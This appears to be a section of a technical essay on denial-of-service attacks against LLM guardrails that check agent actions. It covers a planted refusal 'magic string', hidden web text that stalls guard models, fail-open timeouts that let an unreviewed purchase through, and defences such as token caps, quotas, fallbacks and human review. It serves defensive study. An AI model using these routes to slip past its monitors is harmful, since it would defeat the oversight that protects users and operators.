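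Anthropic published a test phrase that made its Claude models stop with a refusal, so that developers could check how their programs handled one. According to Frichette, in *Claude Magic String Denial of Service*, anyone who got the phrase into a file, a tool's output or a shared conversation could stop the model from responding, and every later request failed until somebody removed the phrase from the history. Frichette links to a report of malware that used the technique. Anthropic had disabled the phrase by May 2026. The phrase stopped the agent's own model rather than a check on its actions, but a workflow that depended on the model's output would have halted in either case.

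In Claude Code, the nearest equivalent to an altered template is the project's instruction file, which Claude Code sends to its classifier. A false warning in that file could influence every check in the project. The classifier can't ignore all warnings in the file, because a project's owner may have a good reason to forbid deployments from a certain branch.

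## Timeouts, failure rules and tested defences

An operator can set a timeout to keep a check from running for many minutes, but then needs a rule for actions whose checks don't finish in time. Zhou and colleagues tested the two simple rules, allowing those actions or blocking them, on a shopping site. No other published experiment seems to compare the two on a guardrail under attack.

### Ten shopping tasks under four conditions

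Zhou and colleagues built a small online shop and gave an agent running on GPT-4o-mini ten tasks, such as searching for products, filling a cart and checking out. Before each action, a guardrail called WebGuard read a text description of the page along with the proposed action, wrote a brief analysis and rated the risk. In three of the four conditions, the pages contained attack text that a human shopper couldn't see.

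| Condition | Tasks completed | Time per step | Tokens per task | Timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean site | 5 of 10 | 1.28 s | 793 | 0 |
| Attack, no timeout | 4 of 10 | 35.28 s | 31,203 | 5 |
| Attack, 30 s timeout, then allow | 6 of 10 | 22.30 s | 2,409 | 17 |
| Attack, 30 s timeout, then block | 3 of 10 | 57.51 s | 5,644 | 34 |

Without a timeout, the attack made each step about 28 times slower, but the agent completed only one fewer task. Task completion is a poor measure of this harm because a purchase that takes 20 minutes still counts as a success. The delay was also uneven across tasks. One checkout task used 168,045 tokens, more than half the total for that condition, while the other nine tasks averaged about 16,000.

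With the fail-open rule, the agent completed more tasks than on the clean site. But ten of the 17 timeouts occurred in the 11-step checkout task, where the agent entered payment details and submitted the purchase without guardrail review. With the fail-closed rule, the harness blocked 34 of 55 actions and the agent completed three tasks.

Ten tasks per condition are too few to compare completion rates. If the choice of rule made no difference, a gap as large as six completed tasks against three would appear in more than a third of such tests. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the fail-open agent beat the clean-site result because timeouts bypassed false alarms, but chance alone could explain a difference of one task. The evidence on individual actions is stronger. The clean site produced no timeouts, and a single unreviewed purchase is enough to show that fail-open can let a purchase through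 without a check.

The 57.51 seconds per step is puzzling, since no check should last longer than 30 seconds. Zhou and colleagues don't explain it, but two explanations fit. The software may have tried each timed-out check three times, which would have made the effective timeout 90 seconds. The 34 blocked actions would then have taken about 90 seconds each, and the other 21 about five seconds each. Alternatively, the researchers may have divided the total time by only the 21 actions that ran. The same figure would then come from 34 waits of 30 seconds and 21 checks of about nine seconds. The five timeouts in the condition without a timeout suggest that some other part of the software also had a time limit.

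The timeout cut the tokens per task from 31,203 to a few thousand, so it limits the bill whichever failure rule applies. The actual saving is probably smaller than the table shows. In the long checkout task, the guard produced about 128 tokens per second. At that speed, 34 checks cut off after 30 seconds would have produced about 131,000 tokens, but the reported total for the whole fail-closed condition is only 56,000. Unless the model ran much more slowly there, the count leaves out some of the output from timed-out checks, and a provider might still charge for that output. A timeout on the user's side also saves nothing if the server keeps generating after the harness stops waiting. A cap on output tokens, sent with the request, avoids this because the server itself stops generating.

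### Filters, token caps and stronger models

Zhou and colleagues also tested a widely used prompt-injection scanner, which could remove attack text before it reaches the guardrail. The scanner put the probability that their attack texts were injections below 0.001, compared with 1.0 for familiar injection phrases. Such scanners are trained to recognise instructions aimed at the agent, whereas these texts read like a fluent safety analysis.

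This result rules out one existing scanner. A scanner trained on this type of text might do better, but nobody seems to have built one. Such a scanner would probably miss some attacks too, as AgentRedGuard did when an unfamiliar model wrote the planted instructions.

A cap on output tokens stops the long analysis but may leave no verdict. In the desktop test, the program found no final answer in the truncated text and treated the action as unsafe. In the multi-agent test, the guard reportedly used up its tokens and passed malicious content that it would normally have blocked. Zhou and colleagues don't say how many times this happened, and elsewhere they call this kind of bypass a plausible consequence of fail-open designs, so the unreviewed purchase is better evidence against failing open.

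Gu and colleagues found the same pattern in other AI systems, where reaching a cap replaces delay with truncated output or refused requests. In one attack they cite, on a chain of several models, the standard protections could either let throughput collapse or discard 96.7% of the data. None of the defences they surveyed had been tested against an attacker who adapted to it.

The level of the cap matters a great deal, however. If checks normally take a share $w$ of a task's time, and the task normally takes $T$ seconds but has a deadline of $D$, Gu and colleagues show that an attack causes a missed deadline only if it makes the checks longer by a factor of more than

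$$1 + \frac{D/T - 1}{w}.$$

If a user will accept a task taking twice as long as usual, every check in the Safety Sentry test, where $w$ was about 0.3, could take up to 4.3 times its normal time. In the StepGuard test, where $w$ was about 0.07, every check could take up to 15 times its normal time. The desktop test capped the guard's output at 4,096 tokens, about 24 times its normal 170, which was far too high to keep most tasks within twice their usual time.

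A cap on each check also doesn't limit the total across a task. Gu and colleagues point out that an attacker can stay just under the cap every time. At 10 milliseconds per token, 50 checks of 4,000 tokens each add more than half an hour. An operator can prevent this with a second budget for the whole task, but must then decide what happens when that budget runs out.

The third defence was a stronger guard model. Zhou and colleagues conclude that this makes matters worse because better models follow the misleading structure more faithfully. Their web-shopping data don't clearly support this. The same text made checks 27.6 times slower on GPT-4o-mini, 6.9 times slower on DeepSeek-R1, a stronger reasoner, and 2.8 times slower on Qwen3.5-9B, the model they used to develop the text. They also didn't compare a small and a large version of the same model under otherwise equal conditions. It is therefore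 unproven whether a stronger guard model reduces or increases the danger.

### Programs that fail open by accident

Operators don't always choose their failure rule deliberately. *When Code Becomes an LLM Call* (Weng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined 496 places where 40 popular open-source agent systems call a language model. In 30 of the systems, it found places where the program responds to an invalid reply by using a default or treating the failure as a normal result.

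One of these is an optional policy check in Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent. It uses a model to judge whether a proposed tool call complies with a security policy. If the model's reply is empty or unreadable, or if the request fails, the program allows the call. Five of the six ways the check can end lead to approval. Two other guards in the same program would block the call after an error, but the error never reaches them because the policy check has already converted it into an ordinary approval.

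Anyone who could overload this check, or make its reply unreadable, would switch it off without the user noticing. Nobody has reported such an attack. Most of the fail-open code seems to matter little for security. Weng and colleagues judged 23 of the 146 cases technically exploitable, and fixing the fail-open rule would have helped to stop the attack in only one of those. But they left out weaknesses that appear only under non-default settings, so they may have excluded the check in Gemini CLI.

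An operator can find this fault cheaply by disconnecting the guard model and proposing an action that needs approval.

### Is there a third way?

Zhou and colleagues conclude that any fixed timeout leaves the attacker with "an exploitable binary outcome", in which the system loses either safety or service. This follows if the guard reads the attacker's text, writes its analysis before its verdict, and can only allow or block the action when time runs out. All the guardrails they tested met or nearly met these conditions, but an operator can change each condition.

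The table below compares some options that they didn't test, using the three routes to denial of service described earlier: more checks, longer checks and wrong refusals.

| Option | More checks | Longer checks | Wrong refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-token verdict | no effect | prevents long analyses | no effect |
| Forced verdict at the cap | no effect | limits them to the cap | no effect |
| Outside text withheld from the check | no effect | prevents those caused by planted text | prevents those caused by planted text |
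| Separate queues and quotas | limits floods | protects other users | no effect |
| Retry limits | prevents endless repeats | no effect | limits wasted work |
| Rule-based fallback | no effect | lets familiar actions continue | no effect |
| Asking a person | no effect | replaces the check with a human wait | allows correction |
| Running only reversible actions | no effect | lets some work continue | lets some work continue |

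No single option closes all three routes, and none of them seems to have faced an adaptive attack on an agent's guardrail.

### Shorter verdicts and less outside text

A guard that gives its verdict in the first token finishes before any reasonable cap applies, so a long analysis can't leave the harness without an answer. In *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (2026), guards that made a single call to a fine-tuned model added 0.12–0.60 seconds per task for robots on safe tasks, while a guard that reasoned about every movement added 22.81 seconds.

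The loss in detection depends on how the operator sets the guard. Anthropic's one-token stage, used alone, missed fewer overeager actions than both stages together, but wrongly blocked 8.5% of harmless calls. That rate is high for permanent use but may be acceptable during an attack. If the second stage stopped responding, a system of this type could block the actions the first stage had flagged and allow the rest. It would block about one harmless action in 12, whereas the fail-closed web agent lost 34 of 55. An attacker could still get harmless actions blocked by planting text that makes the first stage flag them.

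An operator who wants to keep the written analysis could have the harness stop it at the cap and ask the model for a one-word verdict based on what it had written so far. Researchers have developed more refined ways to stop reasoning early, mainly to save money on ordinary questions. *Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking* (2026) distinguishes methods that decide beforehand whether the model needs to reason from those that decide during generation when to stop. Nobody has published how many dangerous actions a guardrail misses when its analysis is cut short in this way. A half-finished analysis that follows the attacker's structure may be a poor basis for a verdict, so the forced answer should probably lean towards blocking.

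RADAR, a recent defence presented in *When Reasoning Goes Astray* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), detects runaway reasoning by tracking how much of the model's internal attention goes to its prompt and to its own earlier output. It uses this to distinguish useful reflection from repeated reconsideration and endless loops, and can often detect a problem before the repetition begins. Adjusting the model's attention at that point lowered the share of looping responses by an average of 9.8 percentage points across five models.

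The gain is modest, and the tests used general reasoning models, not guardrails. Like a probe, the method requires access to the model's internals. Stopping loops wouldn't be enough anyway, because more than half of the results Zhou and colleagues reported for guardrails tested alone didn't involve such loops.

Withholding outside text is the only option in the table that addresses the cause of both long checks and wrong refusals. Claude Code already leaves tool results out of the requests it sends to its classifier, but outside text can still reach the classifier by other routes, including one that the operator controls. According to Anthropic, a company can add a small program that attaches notes to a tool's result, and the classifier reads those notes as context supplied by the application. A program that copied part of a web page into a note would expose the classifier to outside text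 again.

A check that doesn't see outside text can't compare an action with the material that prompted it. In Claude Code, Anthropic relies on the separate probe to find planted instructions. The loss may be small for some dangers, since the classifier was better at catching overeager actions without the extra text. Nobody has published how much delay or how many wrong refusals this design prevents under attack.

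### Queues, quotas and retries

Giving each user a separate queue keeps a poisoned check from delaying other users, though the check itself takes just as long. In the test with four workers and one guardrail, separate guardrails would have spared the other three workers their waits of roughly two minutes. However, separate queues leave some capacity idle, which lengthens the average wait. In the earlier calculation, where 1% of checks take 30 seconds, the mean wait is 7 seconds with ten separate servers and 0.16 seconds with a shared pool of ten.

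Limiting how much of a shared pool one user can occupy keeps most of both benefits. If the pool handles ten checks at a time and each user is limited to two, one poisoned session can tie up at most a fifth of it.

The closest measurement of quotas comes from a system that passes some inputs from a small local model to a shared server, much like a cascade. Gu and colleagues report that attackers flooded the server from many fake accounts. Quotas for each source and priority for known users protected those users, but didn't limit the total work from unknown ones. Adding a limit on that total cut the delay of the slowest 1% of legitimate requests from about 1.7 seconds to 85 milliseconds. But the server then rejected 52.1% of legitimate requests from unknown users, up from 2.8%. Overall accuracy fell from 89.7% to 85.5% because the local model had to answer the rejected requests.

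A quota for agents' checks would involve a similar choice. If the harness blocks actions once the user has reached the quota, the quota doesn't weaken detection. If the harness lets them run without a check, an attacker has a reason to use up the quota.

Retries can prolong a brief overload. According to Anthropic, Claude Code retries a request up to 10 times after a temporary failure, waiting longer each time. If a checking server failed every request and each client made all 10 retries, the server would eventually receive 11 times the normal number of requests. The increasing waits spread these out, and random variation in the waits keeps many clients from retrying at the same moment. An operator can also cap retries at, say, a tenth of first attempts, which limits the increase in total load to 10%.

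Repeating a check is safe because the check changes nothing, but repeating an action may not be. Claude Code doesn't resend a request if the connection breaks after the model has completed a tool call, because resending could run the call twice.

Retrying also doesn't help when the cause of the failure remains. According to the May 2026 version of Anthropic's *Error reference*, an unattended run stopped at once when its conversation was too long for the classifier, since the conversation would only get longer. Planted text that causes a long analysis will probably cause another on the next attempt, so the harness should treat repeated timeouts on the same transcript differently from a general outage. The rule-based guard in *GuardianAgentBench* (2026) lets the agent revise a faulty call a limited number of times, then blocks the call permanently and sends a person the full history, including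 the guard's earlier feedback. A limit like this doesn't weaken detection, but a harmless action that the guard keeps refusing will still be blocked.

### Fixed rules as a fallback

When the model check returns no verdict, fixed rules could determine whether an action proceeds. Rules are fast enough, as a rules-only guard added practically no delay in the robot benchmark. Claude Code already works partly like this, since actions exempt from the classifier continue while the classifier is unavailable.

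Agent-Sentry's results suggest that nearly all work on familiar tasks could continue under the fallback, but much less on unfamiliar ones. The fallback should allow only actions that the model check would also allow, because an attacker could otherwise benefit from forcing the system to use it.

Blocking everything can be dangerous too, particularly for a machine that is already moving. *AuthGuard-R* (2026), a design for robots controlled by language models, rejects ordinary actions if its check fails but still allows a short list of emergency actions authorised in advance, such as stopping, releasing a dangerous force, returning to a marked safe position and asking a person for help. It also forbids the robot to carry out the language model's raw command just because the checking program has crashed. A software agent might similarly need permission to undo a half-finished change.

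### Asking a person, or running what can be undone

Safety Sentry, a guard by Chen and colleagues, can run an action, refuse it or ask the user. The operator sets how confident the guard must be to run an action without asking. Raising this threshold leads to more needless questions and fewer missed ones, but doesn't change the guard's refusals. Chen and colleagues found one setting at which the guard asked about at most 5% of the actions it should have run, and another at which it ran at most 5% of the actions it should have asked about. They didn't test timeouts, but a harness could treat a missing verdict as "ask".

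This protects users from both silent approvals and silent refusals, provided somebody is there to answer carefully. If Codex's reviewer were unavailable and every request went to the user, the user would face 720 questions instead of the three in OpenAI's snapshot. Trębacz and colleagues warn that users who face frequent prompts switch off the restrictions, write overly broad permission rules or approve commands they don't understand. The paid testers mentioned earlier missed most of the dangerous commands, even though no attack was multiplying the prompts. Anthropic also reports that its study of real sessions suggests fewer harmful actions in auto mode than under manual approval. Asking a person therefore makes harmful actions more likely to be missed, and works best for a few actions with serious consequences.

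When a check is late, the harness could also let reversible actions run and hold back the rest, which would limit mistakes to those the user can undo. In the shopping test, the agent could have kept searching and filling the cart, and only the purchase would have waited for a verdict. Somebody has to define in advance which actions qualify, and the list must leave out apparently harmless requests that could send private data to another server. Nobody seems to have measured this rule on a guardrail under attack, although testing it would take only one more condition in the shopping experiment.

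Any of these rules fails if the software doesn't enforce its own timeout. *Stop Means Stop* (2026) tested several agent frameworks and found cases in which a tool's effect still occurred after the framework had reported a timeout. One framework avoided the problem by not allowing timeouts on tools it couldn't cancel. If one time limit covers both the check and the action, an operator could therefore see "timed out" for a payment that goes through a moment later. It is safer to start the tool only after the verdict arrives, so that the tool isn't already running if the check is late.
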